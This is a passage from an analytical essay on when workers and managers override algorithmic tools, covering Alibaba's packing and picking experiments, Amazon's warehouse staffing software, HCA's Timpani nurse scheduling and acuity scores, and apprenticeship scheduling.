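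The saving across all packages was smaller. If packers also deviated on 5.8 percent of packages during the experiment, packages with a 29.5 percent switching rate made up at most about a fifth of the total. A 4.5 percent saving on a fifth of packages is about 0.9 percent overall, or somewhat more if the targeted packages are slower to pack.

Even so, the savings could be large for a company of Alibaba's size. Miller reports a possible saving of more than $2.6 million a year and says that faster packing should outweigh the cost of extra box material. WashU's *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time* (2020) gives an estimate of more than $3 million. Neither article shows the calculation. The main results also cover only switching and packing time, not damage to items.

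No published study appears to have repeated the experiment at another company, so it is best treated as evidence about Alibaba's warehouses in 2018. In a later paper, *A case study on order picking schedule deviations and their contributing factors*, Leroy, Caris and colleagues (2025) used real warehouse data to look for reasons why the collection of goods departs from schedule. They say warehouse research commonly treats this work as fully predictable, and that in most cases it isn't.

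### Prediction without deference

Alibaba's new algorithm predicts packers' choices more than it defers to them. It changes the software's instruction to suit what packers usually do, without asking the packer handling the order. The warehouse defers to her afterwards, if she takes another box and it lets her choice stand. Packers could do this with the original algorithm too. Alibaba could instead have tried to enforce the software's choice, as Amazon planned to do more strictly with its staffing software in 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026).

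Prediction has a clear advantage over the reject button that the hotel housekeepers were afraid to press, because a packer who gets a suitable box the first time has nothing to refuse. But the model learns from switches that packers have already made, so it would learn little in a warehouse where they were afraid to switch boxes.

The new algorithm can also help when the packer is right, even though it has no record of her reason. If packers keep moving wine glasses to a larger box, the model can learn to predict the switch, and the software can suggest that box to everyone. It would do much worse with a fact that applies to a single order, such as a dented carton that no longer fits. It would also miss the chance to use a smaller box for the squashed coat, because the model predicts only switches to larger boxes.

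Sometimes a larger box is the wrong remedy. If a kettle's recorded dimensions are too small, packers will keep switching to larger boxes and the software will learn to allow more space, but correcting the record would improve every plan that includes the kettle. If packers choose large boxes mainly for convenience, the software may turn their habit into the official instruction. Once most of these orders go out in large boxes, the warehouse also stops collecting evidence on whether the small ones would have worked.

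For these reasons, a lower switching rate isn't necessarily an improvement. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites the packing study as evidence that workers' discretion or resistance reduces the value of algorithmic advice. That fairly describes many complexity deviations, but in an information deviation the worker has the better solution by definition, so preventing it would make the work worse.

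Skill at overriding may also vary between people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. That is a strong argument against deferring to every judge, but a rule based on the average would also block the good overrides made by the other 10 percent. Packing is a very different job, with faster feedback, so the proportions could easily differ. A warehouse could check whose switches save time or prevent damage.

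Alibaba could also ask packers why they switched boxes. Hive, which provides packing software for fulfillment centers, requires a packer who rejects the suggested box to select a reason, such as "too big" or "too small", before choosing another. According to Hive's *How does the suggested box work in the fulfillment center*, these answers improve later suggestions. "Too small" could mean a wrong measurement, a fragile item, or an awkward arrangement, but a few more options would distinguish these. However, asking for a reason adds a step, and packers in a hurry may press whichever one comes first.

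Other researchers have tried to learn how people pack, rather than when they will depart from a plan. For *iPack* (2025), participants clicked on objects in the order they would pack them. The method scores a packing plan by counting how often it stacks objects in a way that people would be unlikely to choose. Using this score could make instructions easier to follow without always requiring a larger box, although the sequence people prefer may not be faster or safer.

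McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) suggest a way to build real deference into the same mathematical approach. They model both whether a person would follow a recommendation and what she would do without one. In a warehouse, the software could leave the box recommendation blank for orders that packers handle well unaided. Sun and colleagues wrote that AI should support people while "always empowering human judgment, oversight and discretion," and leaving the recommendation blank would give packers more discretion than making it more accurate.

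### Who hands out the picking lists

In 2019, a group that included some of the same researchers ran another experiment at Alibaba to test whether workers care who appears to assign their work. The subjects were pickers, who collect goods from the shelves, usually about 20 items per list. Bing Bai, one of the researchers, explains in Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* that pickers worry about favoritism because some lists have heavier items or longer walks.

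Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, followed 50 hourly-paid pickers for 15 days. Half received their pick lists from a manager, and the other half scanned a barcode to see theirs on a handheld device. The same algorithm chose the lists for both groups, and the researchers kept the difficulty equal. Pickers who got their lists from the device rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, a large difference. They also worked 15.56 to 17.86 percent more efficiently, based on the number of items and the time spent. The lower figure adjusts for differences in the workers, the time of day and the workload, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*.

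The researchers had data on 4,486 lists but only 108 daily questionnaires, about two per worker (Olin Business School, 2021). Productivity rose more among pickers who cared about the difficulty of their lists, which supports the fairness explanation. But before the experiment, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table. Neither group kept that system, so the difference between them may partly reflect a manager slowing people down rather than an algorithm speeding them up.

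A second field experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results. In online experiments, people in the United States who imagined being pickers also considered the algorithm fairer, but this is not evidence of how fast they would work. Later research is mixed. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes studies in which AI management reduced motivation because people thought it could not make respectful or empathetic judgments. AI management tended to do better where workers valued consistency and expected human managers to be biased.

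The managers in the Alibaba experiment had no real discretion. A manager with discretion might give a light list to someone with a bad back, or to a friend, and the other pickers couldn't easily tell which reason it was. So even a sensible override can look unfair, especially if the reason has to stay private. This is less of a problem when workers make their own choices within a fixed set of tasks, as the housekeepers wanted to do with their rooms.

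## Amazon's staffing software: managers' overrides and the plan to limit them

At Amazon, the overrides come from managers, who decide where other people work. The company has been testing software that calculates how many workers each area of a warehouse needs and recommends whom to move. Business Insider reported in June and July 2026, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that some managers had been ignoring the recommendations or finding ways around them, and that Amazon planned to make that harder. Some of these managers probably had information the software lacked, while others seem to have been holding on to spare staff.

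### How the software moves people

One system, DOPLERS, calculates staffing plans. A second, Full Facility Load Balancing, recommends moving workers as conditions change, and a third, Right Link Station, automatically records when workers in support roles check in. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 gives these descriptions in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), its long summary of the July report.

Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing software forecasts package volumes, recalculates staffing about every three minutes and flags workers who could move from an overstaffed spot to a busier one. The pilot focuses on Container Build, where workers load packages into outbound carts. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), Amazon aimed to bring the tool to all its robotics-enabled fulfillment centers in North America within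 the year.

The documents projected annual savings of $193 million and nearly 7 million labor hours, equal to roughly 3,400 full-time jobs. The dollar figure appears to be the hours multiplied by a plausible labor cost of about $28 an hour, so its accuracy depends on the hours estimate. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models rather than real productivity.

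### What the managers objected to

Several managers said the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume and recommended staffing cuts that didn't fit what was happening on the floor. Short dips are difficult for any scheduler that moves people, because walking takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker needs 4 minutes to walk to another area and 4 to walk back. If she leaves when volume drops and starts back when it recovers, a 10-minute dip lets her work 6 minutes in the other area but makes her miss 4 minutes of work in her own, a net gain of 2 minutes. A 6-minute dip gives a net loss of 2 minutes, and an 8-minute dip breaks even.

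Three minutes into a dip, the software may be unable to tell which kind it is. A manager who can see a crew clearing a jam further up the conveyor might know. Amazon could have the software wait for several low readings in a row, which would prevent some pointless moves but also delay useful ones.

Managers also complained that:

- the software took workers away from areas where the need was urgent;
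- it stopped managers from reassigning people who had nothing to do;
- workers couldn't receive a new assignment while the different systems synchronized;
- automated staffing changes left packages circulating through the building instead of getting processed the first time.

The synchronization problem sounds like an ordinary software fault, which Amazon can fix without giving managers more say. The circulating packages are a more serious problem if the staffing changes caused them, because every extra lap takes up conveyor space that new packages need. The manager who reported this wanted the system turned off until Amazon had repaired it.

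Another manager asked on Slack whether the software accounted for the fact that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, is much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds. A plan that treats workers as interchangeable will sometimes leave a busy area short of capacity. But height and age are crude guides to how well somebody does a job, and assigning work by age invites discrimination. Amazon already measures individual speed in many roles and could use that instead, though it would then have to decide how often to give Henry the hardest work because he is good at it.

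Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcement, one warehouse manager asked on Slack for someone to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager replied that the team was turning it off for the time being. Other managers made the same request or asked that warehouse leaders be able to turn it off themselves.

The published accounts don't say why the first manager switched the software off, so the episode is poor evidence that the software was wrong. Switching it off before discussing the reason still seems sensible in a pilot, because a bad staffing rule can quickly cause a backlog. Amazon would learn from the override only if someone then asked the manager to explain it.

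### Spare workers and hidden hours

According to Amazon's documents, some sites had more staff than they needed, some managers "hid" hours by editing time records, and some used loopholes to get around the rules. The Slack messages, as IT之家 reports them, suggest that some managers wanted to keep people in their own areas to protect productivity there, and some thought the work needed more people than the software recommended.

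Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, heard about hidden hours from the workers' side. In their ethnography of Amazon fulfillment centers, one worker explained that managers can open an employee's activity record, click on the time bar and edit it. The worker said they often do this to avoid a poor figure for throughput per hour:

throughput per hour = total volume ÷ total hours worked

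The research began in September 2020 and lasted two years, so if the worker was right, the practice is older than the current pilot.

An invented example shows why overstaffing and hidden hours might go together. Suppose a worker can load 100 packages an hour, and the north and south docks each receive 800 an hour. North has ten workers and south has six, so the software recommends moving two people south. If north's manager refuses, her dock keeps up while south falls 200 packages further behind every hour. Her throughput is 80 packages per labor hour, when it would have been 100 with eight workers. If she records two of her workers under another activity, her reported throughput rises to 100 and the overstaffing disappears from her numbers.

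Now suppose the manager at north refuses to move the two workers because she knows that her dock's volume is about to jump to 1,000 packages an hour. This private information is a much better reason to refuse, but it doesn't establish that the workers should stay. The two docks will have 1,800 packages an hour to load and enough workers for 1,600, so they will fall 200 behind each hour wherever the two work. Keeping them at north is best if, for example, its trucks leave first. The manager may know less than the software about the other dock, even if she knows more about her own. If she reported the expected jump, the software could search for spare workers elsewhere in the building.

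If a manager keeps all ten workers but hides two people's hours, she undermines her case for needing ten. The record will show eight people loading 1,000 packages, and anyone who plans from it or trains a model on it will conclude that eight are enough.

Neither a count of overrides nor the adherence rate can show whether a manager overrode the software because she knew volume was about to jump or because she wanted to protect her dock. A longer record of her overrides might show the difference. A manager who acts on what she sees should sometimes offer people to other areas, because she will also notice when work is drying up. One who only keeps people is more likely to be protecting her numbers, although she could also be running an area that the software regularly understaffs. Comparing the volume she predicted with the volume that arrived would help to rule out understaffing.

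Amazon could also judge managers partly on how the whole building performs. If managers look good when their own area does well, even an honest manager has some reason to keep two extra people in case volume rises. The change would give her less reason to do that, and her remaining overrides would probably be a better guide to what her area needs. The published accounts of the documents focus on restricting overrides and don't mention such a change.

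### Amazon's case for enforcement

Amazon concluded that good recommendations were necessary but not enough. According to one document, manual changes and old habits weaken even the best model unless the system itself enforces limits. Amazon also couldn't truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement, according to another document.

The measurement argument is partly right. If the software recommends moving two people south and the manager keeps them, nobody finds out how the move would have gone. Looking only at accepted recommendations doesn't solve this, because managers probably accepted the sensible ones more often, which would make the software look better than it is. Hidden hours also distort the record of how many people did the work.

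Amazon can test much of the software's output without making managers follow it. A forecast of 800 packages is wrong if 1,000 arrive, regardless of who was working on the dock. Amazon can also test the complaint about brief dips by counting in its logs how often volume recovered within a few minutes of a recommended cut. To measure the effect of moving people, however, it has to move some, which it could do by enforcing the advice in some places or periods and leaving managers free in others. If it enforced the advice everywhere, it couldn't see what the managers' choices would have achieved.

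Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that managers at BFI4, Amazon's flagship fulfillment center near Seattle, had once staffed stations using Excel and intuition. From about 2014, Amazon brought spreadsheet specialists from its warehouses to Seattle and had engineers turn the specialists' methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

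In the spring of 2019, executives told BFI4's managers to rely on AutoFlow, which updated its advice every 15 minutes. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, summed up the early instruction as "let the train run into the wall" and learn from the crash. He found this instruction hard to accept because he believed his team would have done better than the software. AutoFlow moved workers to new stations after modest changes in demand, then sent them back a couple of hours later. It improved over time, according to the article, and Amazon moved its troubleshooting staff from individual warehouses to an office in Arizona, where they could monitor several warehouses at once.

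This supports Amazon's view that managers who step in too early can prevent software from improving. But the article gives no figures for the improvement or for the effects of the early mistakes. BFI4's managers could also still override AutoFlow if they saw something go wrong, so the software improved without a complete ban on overrides. Seven years later, managers were again complaining about software that overreacted to small changes. The newer tool recalculates about five times as often, which gives it more chances to overreact.

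The plans for 2026 went further. One planning document included the line "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," in the English wording that Shopifreaks reproduces. Amazon planned to limit how far managers could depart from the recommendations, and one of its measures of success for the year was fewer manual interventions in staffing. That is a weak measure, because enforcement reduces interventions whether the advice is good or bad. Backlogs, late packages and labor hours would be more informative.

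Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July report was incorrect. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites to give managers better information, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. A spokesperson said the Slack channel had only a handful of managers and was for collecting feedback on the pilot, and that some of the quoted material came from an early planning document. The company said the problems described were neither widespread nor persistent, and that it would adjust the system before any wider rollout.

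Much of this is reasonable. People use a feedback channel to report faults, so its messages would make almost any new system look bad, and companies often drop early plans. But the claim that managers still decide is harder to reconcile with the Slack exchange, because the product manager could only switch enforcement off if it had been on. Managers might have had the final say at most sites, or by July, but at least one had to ask for it back earlier in the year.

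Amazon's public descriptions of its tools also vary. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presents Eluna as an AI system that helps operators make better-informed decisions. The profile of Kamnani in *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, another company page, describes a labor-planning platform for more than 100 North American sort centers that is moving the organization toward "hands-off-the-wheel" planning. But the platform supports weekly plans, and automating those could still leave managers free to move people during a shift.

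Amazon does not appear to have published results from the pilot. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which discusses Business Insider's report on the overrides, leaves open whether the system would work better without human involvement.

### What workers see of their managers' discretion

Managers and Amazon don't speak for the workers who get moved. Cheon and Erickson interviewed 16 workers from 16 fulfillment centers in 12 states and spent long periods reading three worker-run online communities. They interviewed no managers and had no access to the warehouse floor. People who join these forums may also have more complaints than their colleagues, or more interest in beating the system. The study is therefore better evidence of how managers' discretion affects workers than of how often managers misuse it.

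Workers depend on that discretion when the tracking system gets something wrong. It may record several minutes without a scan as "time off task", and one interviewee said that more than two hours of this meant instant dismissal. A conveyor breakdown can also damage a worker's numbers. She then has to explain to a manager what happened, and the manager can correct the record or give her a warning. Cheon and Erickson call the manager in this role a "context prober", someone who checks whether an odd number has an innocent explanation.

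Locking the time records would prevent managers from disguising overstaffing, but it would also prevent them from correcting the record of a worker whose scanner had logged out. Amazon could instead let managers keep editing the records but require a reason that someone else can check. The current arrangement is hardly fair to everyone either. One worker, whom the system had wrongly recorded as taking an hour's break, felt lucky to be on good terms with management and thought others might have had trouble.

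Workers also find ways around the software, which raises the same question of who ends up worse off. A picker who gets a badly spread-out route can log out of the scanner for five minutes, until the system gives the route to somebody else, then log back in and probably get a better one. This resembles a manager keeping spare staff, because a colleague ends up with the long walk. Another worker described scanning ten copies of a book first, then shelving them in one pile. This may be quicker, and it harms nobody if the count is right, but it also makes the worker look faster than they are. Staffing software that relied on such records could overestimate how much the next person can do.

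Good managers consider some things that throughput doesn't measure. One interviewee, who had helped to run a picking area, tried to vary people's tasks so that nobody picked all day. When volume was high, she sometimes forgot and had someone pick for ten hours. A scheduler could do better than a busy person here, because it can apply a limit on time in one task every day. Someone at Amazon would have to set that limit and accept the extra labor hours it would require, and the public accounts of the pilot don't mention such a limit.

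## Nurse staffing: shift schedules, acuity scores and the right to override

Staffing a hospital ward involves two decisions. Weeks ahead, a manager or a scheduler decides how many nurses will work each shift, and which ones. When the shift begins, the nurse in charge divides the patients among them. The first decision limits the second, because nobody can divide the patients well if too few nurses are working or if hardly any of them have much experience.

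Some nurses in the United States say a scheduling tool called Timpani ignores their requests, and many say the scores hospital software gives patients' needs don't match what they see at the bedside. As at Amazon, the public evidence is mostly workers' complaints and company figures. Neither shows whether patients do better or worse with the software.

### How an acuity score becomes a number of nurses

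Patient acuity means how much nursing care a patient needs, and hospitals often express it as a score. Software can calculate the score from the electronic health record and predict how many hours of care the patient will take. Adding up those hours for the ward gives a staffing number:

nurses needed = total hours of care ÷ hours of care one nurse can give, rounded up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ward has 12 patients and each nurse can give 10 hours of care in a 12-hour shift, because breaks and handovers take up the rest. At 3 p.m. two of the patients get much worse, and their nurse is too busy looking after them to update their records. At 4 p.m. the software works out how many nurses the night shift needs.

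| Patient's need | Hours of care each | Actual patients | Patients in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| High | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total hours** | | **58** | **50** |
| **Nurses needed** | | **6** | **5** |

With five nurses on shift, the ward is 8 hours of care short, and the way patients are divided among them can make this worse. If one nurse gets both of the sicker patients and a low-need one, the scores put her load at 10 hours when it is really 18. The day nurse can prevent this by warning the nurse in charge, who can assign the two sicker patients to different nurses. The ward will still be 8 hours short unless somebody corrects the scores and finds a sixth nurse.

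Late charting doesn't always reduce the number of nurses. If the true total had been 60 hours, the record would have shown 52, and both numbers round up to six nurses. But when the error takes the total below a threshold, the ward loses a nurse. The remaining five will probably chart late too, which could lower the next score. Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, described this "vicious cycle" in 2024 and said it happened daily.

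According to the union, acuity software leaves out many of the educational, emotional and social needs of patients and their families. For example, a patient with excellent vital signs may still need an hour of a nurse's time to learn to inject insulin before going home. A hospital could add teaching to the score, but nurses would then have to chart it too.

Nurses' own estimates can also be skewed, because a nurse who rates her patients as sicker may get more help or a lighter load, much as an Amazon manager gains from keeping two spare workers. Hospitals have good reason to want a score that applies the same rules to every ward, since it makes ratings harder to inflate.

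### Who built Timpani and who can change its schedules

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, launched Timpani at nine sites in 2023. HCA built the system with the data company Palantir, according to *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*, a Becker's Hospital Review report on a presentation by two HCA managers. The company's magazine omits Palantir when it calls Timpani a platform that colleagues created, as does Justice's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* when it says HCA developed the system internally. By October 2026 about 130 of HCA's 190 locations had Timpani, according to *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by Wired.

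HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) describes how Timpani combines a forecast of patient numbers with a profile of the roles each nurse can fill and the shifts she prefers. It then runs millions of scenarios to find the best schedule for the unit. Nurses had told the company that each shift needed a good mix of experience and licenses, so the software accounts for this. Ben Spears, who leads the product, said his team had to work out what was "native — or human — knowledge" and convert it into a system. According to an American Hospital Association article (AHA, 2025), HCA's staffing models also use patient acuity. A schedule made weeks ahead can't use the scores of patients who haven't arrived yet, so acuity probably matters more for adjusting a shift that is about to start.

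In 2023 a manager reviewed every schedule the system produced. One nursing director said in the HCA article that she had reassured worried staff by promising to check the schedules herself. HCA still says that nursing leaders make the final decisions. But nurses told Wired that some local managers who could edit the schedules at first now have to send problem shifts to a central team at headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without talking to the nurses directly.

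Both accounts could be true if the nursing leaders who decide are in Nashville. That would be a big change for a nurse in Florida, because her manager may know that two colleagues would trade shifts, or that a new nurse isn't ready to work without support. The central team probably knows neither, but it can treat hospitals more consistently and has less reason to do favors for friends.

Wells and Park (2026) describe a similar loss of local control in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the research organization AI Now Institute. It opens with a nurse named Susan arriving for a 7 p.m. shift that she had asked not to work. She has spent the week looking for someone on staff who can override the scheduling system. Susan is a fictional composite of several real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates the problem but can't be verified. The report draws on focus groups, workshop feedback,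 and industry and news sources. Focus groups can identify problems, but they can't show how many of HCA's nurses have them.

Nurses who took part in the report said the scheduling software had made them work six shifts in a row, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish. This could happen even if the software limits each nurse to three shifts a week, because a nurse could work Thursday, Friday and Saturday one week and Sunday, Monday and Tuesday the next. If this is the cause, HCA could fix it by limiting consecutive shifts, a rule that software applies more reliably than a busy manager does.

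### What HCA's percentages measure

HCA reported in April 2025 that Timpani had met 98 percent of nurses' requests for days off. By October 2026, HCA said Timpani scheduled nurses on only 1 percent of the days they had asked to have off, which the company calls red days. A schedule that ignored requests would meet about 57 percent of them by chance, because a nurse who works three shifts a week is off four days out of seven.

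Lee Barker, a nurse at an HCA psychiatric center in Missouri, told Wired that within a year of Timpani's arrival, essentially every nurse at the center had been given a shift on a red day. Barker said this had been unheard of before. Barker struggled to trade one such shift and had to delay a long-planned doctor's appointment. If a nurse asks for 50 days off in a year and the system refuses 1 percent of requests at random, she has about a 40 percent chance of at least one refusal. So Barker's center probably had a higher refusal rate than average, or its nurses made many more requests. The average across 130 locations could easily be low even if a few had much higher rates.

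Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, complained that she requested 50 specific 12-hour shifts over four months and that more than half the time the software gave her other shifts, often on consecutive days. This doesn't contradict HCA's figure, which counts only requests for days off. HCA could grant nearly all of those and still deny most requests for specific shifts.

The company's figure for experience has a similar problem. More than 98 percent of schedules include a mix of skills and experience, according to a paper by HCA executive Michael Schlosser that Wired quoted. Retzloff, who has ten years of bedside experience, described recent shifts that she worked with four junior nurses and nobody else. By her account, the sickest patients had to wait because the other nurses needed her guidance with milder cases. Such a shift still counts as a mix if Retzloff is considered experienced.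 A better measure would show whether every shift has enough experienced nurses for the number of very sick patients.

Nurses also said Timpani scheduled too few people on Sundays and ignored their preferences about weekend work. These complaints partly conflict, because giving more nurses Sunday off leaves fewer at work, so even a perfect scheduler couldn't satisfy everyone with a fixed number of staff. HCA blames a shortage of nurses across the industry, while National Nurses United says 1.3 million licensed nurses are choosing not to work and would come back if conditions were better. If the union is right, hospitals could ease the conflict by making the job more attractive, perhaps with higher pay for Sundays, but not by letting nurses override the scheduler.

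### Managers' time, nurses' time and patients

HCA's strongest evidence concerns managers' time. Its managers said in 2023 that the new process had cut the time they spent on scheduling from 10–20 hours a month to one hour. In the abstract of *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, Schlosser reports a less dramatic result, with an AI tool, presumably Timpani, reducing the work to 2 or 3 hours per scheduling cycle at one site. More than 1,000 nursing departments use the tool, but a result from one site may not hold for the rest.

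Some of the work that managers no longer do may have moved to the nurses, who told Wired they now spend longer trying to trade shifts and appeal schedules. Barker and Retzloff said that when an appeal fails, an attempt to swap the shift succeeds only about half the time. If a manager saves 15 hours a month on a unit of 40 nurses, the hospital still loses time overall when nurses spend an average of more than 22.5 extra minutes each a month on swaps and appeals.

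Randy Fagin, a physician who speaks for HCA on patient safety, argues in AHA's *HCA’s AI-Driven Patient Safety Evolution, Part 2* that staffing used to vary remarkably depending on who did it, and that taking this work away from managers frees them to lead. Some of that variation probably came from differences in skill or from favoritism, but some may have come from managers who knew their units as well as the Canadian clerks knew their surgeons.

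Schlosser wrote that Timpani also reduced HCA's reliance on expensive contract nurses and increased retention. Barker claims that several colleagues quit over Timpani and that workplace injuries rose during its first 12 months at the center. Both statements could be true, since one center can lose staff while the company as a whole keeps more of them, but neither comes with a published comparison to confirm it. Angelique Russell, a former data science manager, sued HCA in July 2026, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about Timpani. She also alleges that the company routinely deleted the data behind the schedules, preventing an audit. HCA had not formally responded in court by early October.

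HCA seems well placed to find out how Timpani affects patients. Its chief clinical officer, Michael Cuffe, told Justice that the company tries new ideas in 10 or 15 hospitals first and expands them once it is statistically certain that they improve care. HCA has also run large clinical studies on preventing infections. It introduced Timpani to its hospitals in waves over three years, so it could have compared infections, falls or deaths at hospitals that had the system with those at hospitals still waiting for it. HCA does not appear to have published such a comparison.

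### What the nurse surveys show

The most quoted survey of nurses on this subject is now nearly three years old. National Nurses United heard from more than 2,300 of its members between January and March 2024. Half said their employer used algorithms to determine patient acuity, and 69 percent of those, or roughly 800 nurses, said the result didn't match their own assessment.

The survey also found that some nurses couldn't change what the software produced, but these figures are not about acuity or staffing:

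- Twenty-nine percent said that they couldn't change software-generated assessments in facilities that use devices to capture images and sound, for example to score pain or assess wounds.
- Forty percent said that they couldn't modify scores that predict a patient's outcome or risk of complications, or show whether the patient is on schedule to go home.

So the survey doesn't reveal how many nurses can correct an acuity score when they think it is wrong.

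The survey is good evidence that disagreement with these scores is common among union members who answered. Members with a complaint were probably more likely to reply, and the union was campaigning for an immediate pause on AI in health care, so the share among all nurses could be lower. The 69 percent figure also doesn't show whether the nurses or the software were right, or whether the scores were too high or too low. Kennedy said they were too low, which fits the problem of late charting. A hospital could check by having observers time the care that a sample of patients receive and comparing those times with the software's and the nurses' forecasts. It would also have to record care that patients needed but nobody had time to give, or an understaffed ward would look as if it had enough nurses.

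*AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey in which 65 percent of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioral tracking. This figure doesn't measure the quality of schedules or scores, but nurses who feel watched may be less willing to depart from them, just as the hotel housekeepers were afraid to press "reject".

### What a right to override needs

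A hospital can allow nurses to overrule the software but still make it almost impossible. Nurses first need the authority to do it. At one hospital, nurses were preparing to picket when management issued a memo saying that only a licensed registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of care needed. Shin, one of the nurses, told National Nurses United's magazine that it was now up to the nurses to enforce this by insisting, for example, that a certain patient needed their own nurse. Under such a memo, a nurse in the ward with 12 patients could correct the two scores and raise the requirement to six. The hospital would still need somebody on call and a manager with the budget to bring that person in.

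A clear acuity score can help nurses argue for more staff. The nurse in *I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, by Michael Kennedy and Isobel Cockerell, complains that new software gave patients a score "on a scale of one to infinity" which nobody understood. It didn't show whether a patient's needs were low, medium or high, so nurses could no longer cite it when they asked for more staff. The nurse objects to an unclear score rather than to scoring, which had helped nurses support their own judgment.

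Time matters just as much, because a nurse who is too busy to chart won't have time to write an appeal either. A central team that replies within a few days might be adequate for next month's schedule, but not for a shift that starts in three hours. The nurse in charge should probably be able to change the numbers for the coming shift and explain why afterwards.

Nurses also need to know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable override. Scientific American described in February 2026 how a nurse named Hart was ordered to give a patient fluids after an AI-generated alert. Hart refused, believing that fluids could cause a life-threatening complication. The argument escalated until a physician overheard it and ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart's objection was based on clinical reasoning but came across as defiance, and it succeeded because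 someone with more authority happened to be nearby.

National Nurses United has campaigned for this protection, holding more than 20 demonstrations by March 2025, according to Periop Leader (2025). California's legislature passed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding clinical decision support (software that informs decisions about patients' care). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. Azra Bihorac explains in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that Newsom objected to having the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise.

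If the law protected nurses from retaliation for every override, it would also protect a nurse who carelessly ignored a correct warning. If it protected only sound overrides, somebody would have to judge them, and a labor official is an odd choice. But legislators could have a panel of nurses and physicians decide whether an override was sound and leave the Labor Commissioner to decide whether the hospital retaliated.

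Wells and Park say that nurses often have to work with untested tools and get no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. A nurse could be blamed for overriding a correct score or for following a wrong one. AB 2575 would have limited the use of a clinician's failure to override as a defense against liability. Without such a limit, a hospital could buy a faulty tool, encourage staff to follow it, and then argue that the nurse should have overridden it. The veto message doesn't discuss this part of the bill.

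Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when decision support informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work legally reserved for licensed staff. Bot Mutiny reports that he also signed SB 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on AI when they fire or discipline workers. SB 947 would not protect Hart from a human manager who saw the refusal as insubordination. Even AB 2575 might not have helped a nurse who objected to a sixth shift in a row, because a work schedule may not count as clinical decision support.

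Unions can try to fill these gaps through contracts. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in their new agreement, which a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette headline calls "a first" (*Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026). In Missouri, the union of about 500 nurses at Barker's center has filed a grievance saying HCA doesn't do enough to honor their scheduling preferences, and the dispute is likely to go to arbitration. National Nurses United says HCA has refused its requests for information about the technology, so the nurses may have to argue their case without knowing how Timpani weighs a preference against a gap in the schedule.

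## Learning from experts' choices: a labor ward and delivery routes

HCA asked its nurses what a good shift needs and wrote their answers into Timpani. That only works for knowledge people can state. A scheduler can also learn from experts' past decisions and predict what they would choose next. Researchers have tried this on a simulated labor ward in Boston and on thousands of Amazon delivery routes. The software predicted the experts' choices fairly well in both cases, though this doesn't show that the choices were good.

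### How apprenticeship scheduling works

Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, start from an observation about experts. They can usually list what they consider, such as a deadline or a free bed, but find it harder to explain how they weigh one thing against another. So the experts supply the list, and the software infers the weighing from their decisions:

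1. At each moment, it records the options open to the expert, the features of each option and the one she chose.
2. It pairs the chosen option with each one she passed over, and subtracts the features of one from those of the other.
3. It trains a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, on these differences. "Chosen minus passed over" gets the label 1, and the reverse gets 0.
4. Given new options, it compares every pair and recommends the option with the highest total score.

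Suppose one labor bed is free and three women are waiting for it (the numbers are made up). A's cervix has dilated to 4 centimeters, and she has waited 50 minutes. B is at 7 centimeters and has waited 10 minutes, and C is at 3 centimeters and has waited 30. The nurse gives the bed to B. When another bed opens shortly afterwards, she gives it to A.

| Comparison | Difference in dilation (cm) | Difference in waiting time (min) | Label |
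|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | +3 | −40 | 1 |
| B minus C | +4 | −20 | 1 |
| A minus C | +1 | +20 | 1 |

The software also adds the three reversed comparisons, with the signs flipped and the label 0. After the first decision, two simple rules fit equally well: choose the woman furthest along, or choose the one who has waited least. The second decision eliminates the waiting-time rule, because A had waited longer than C.

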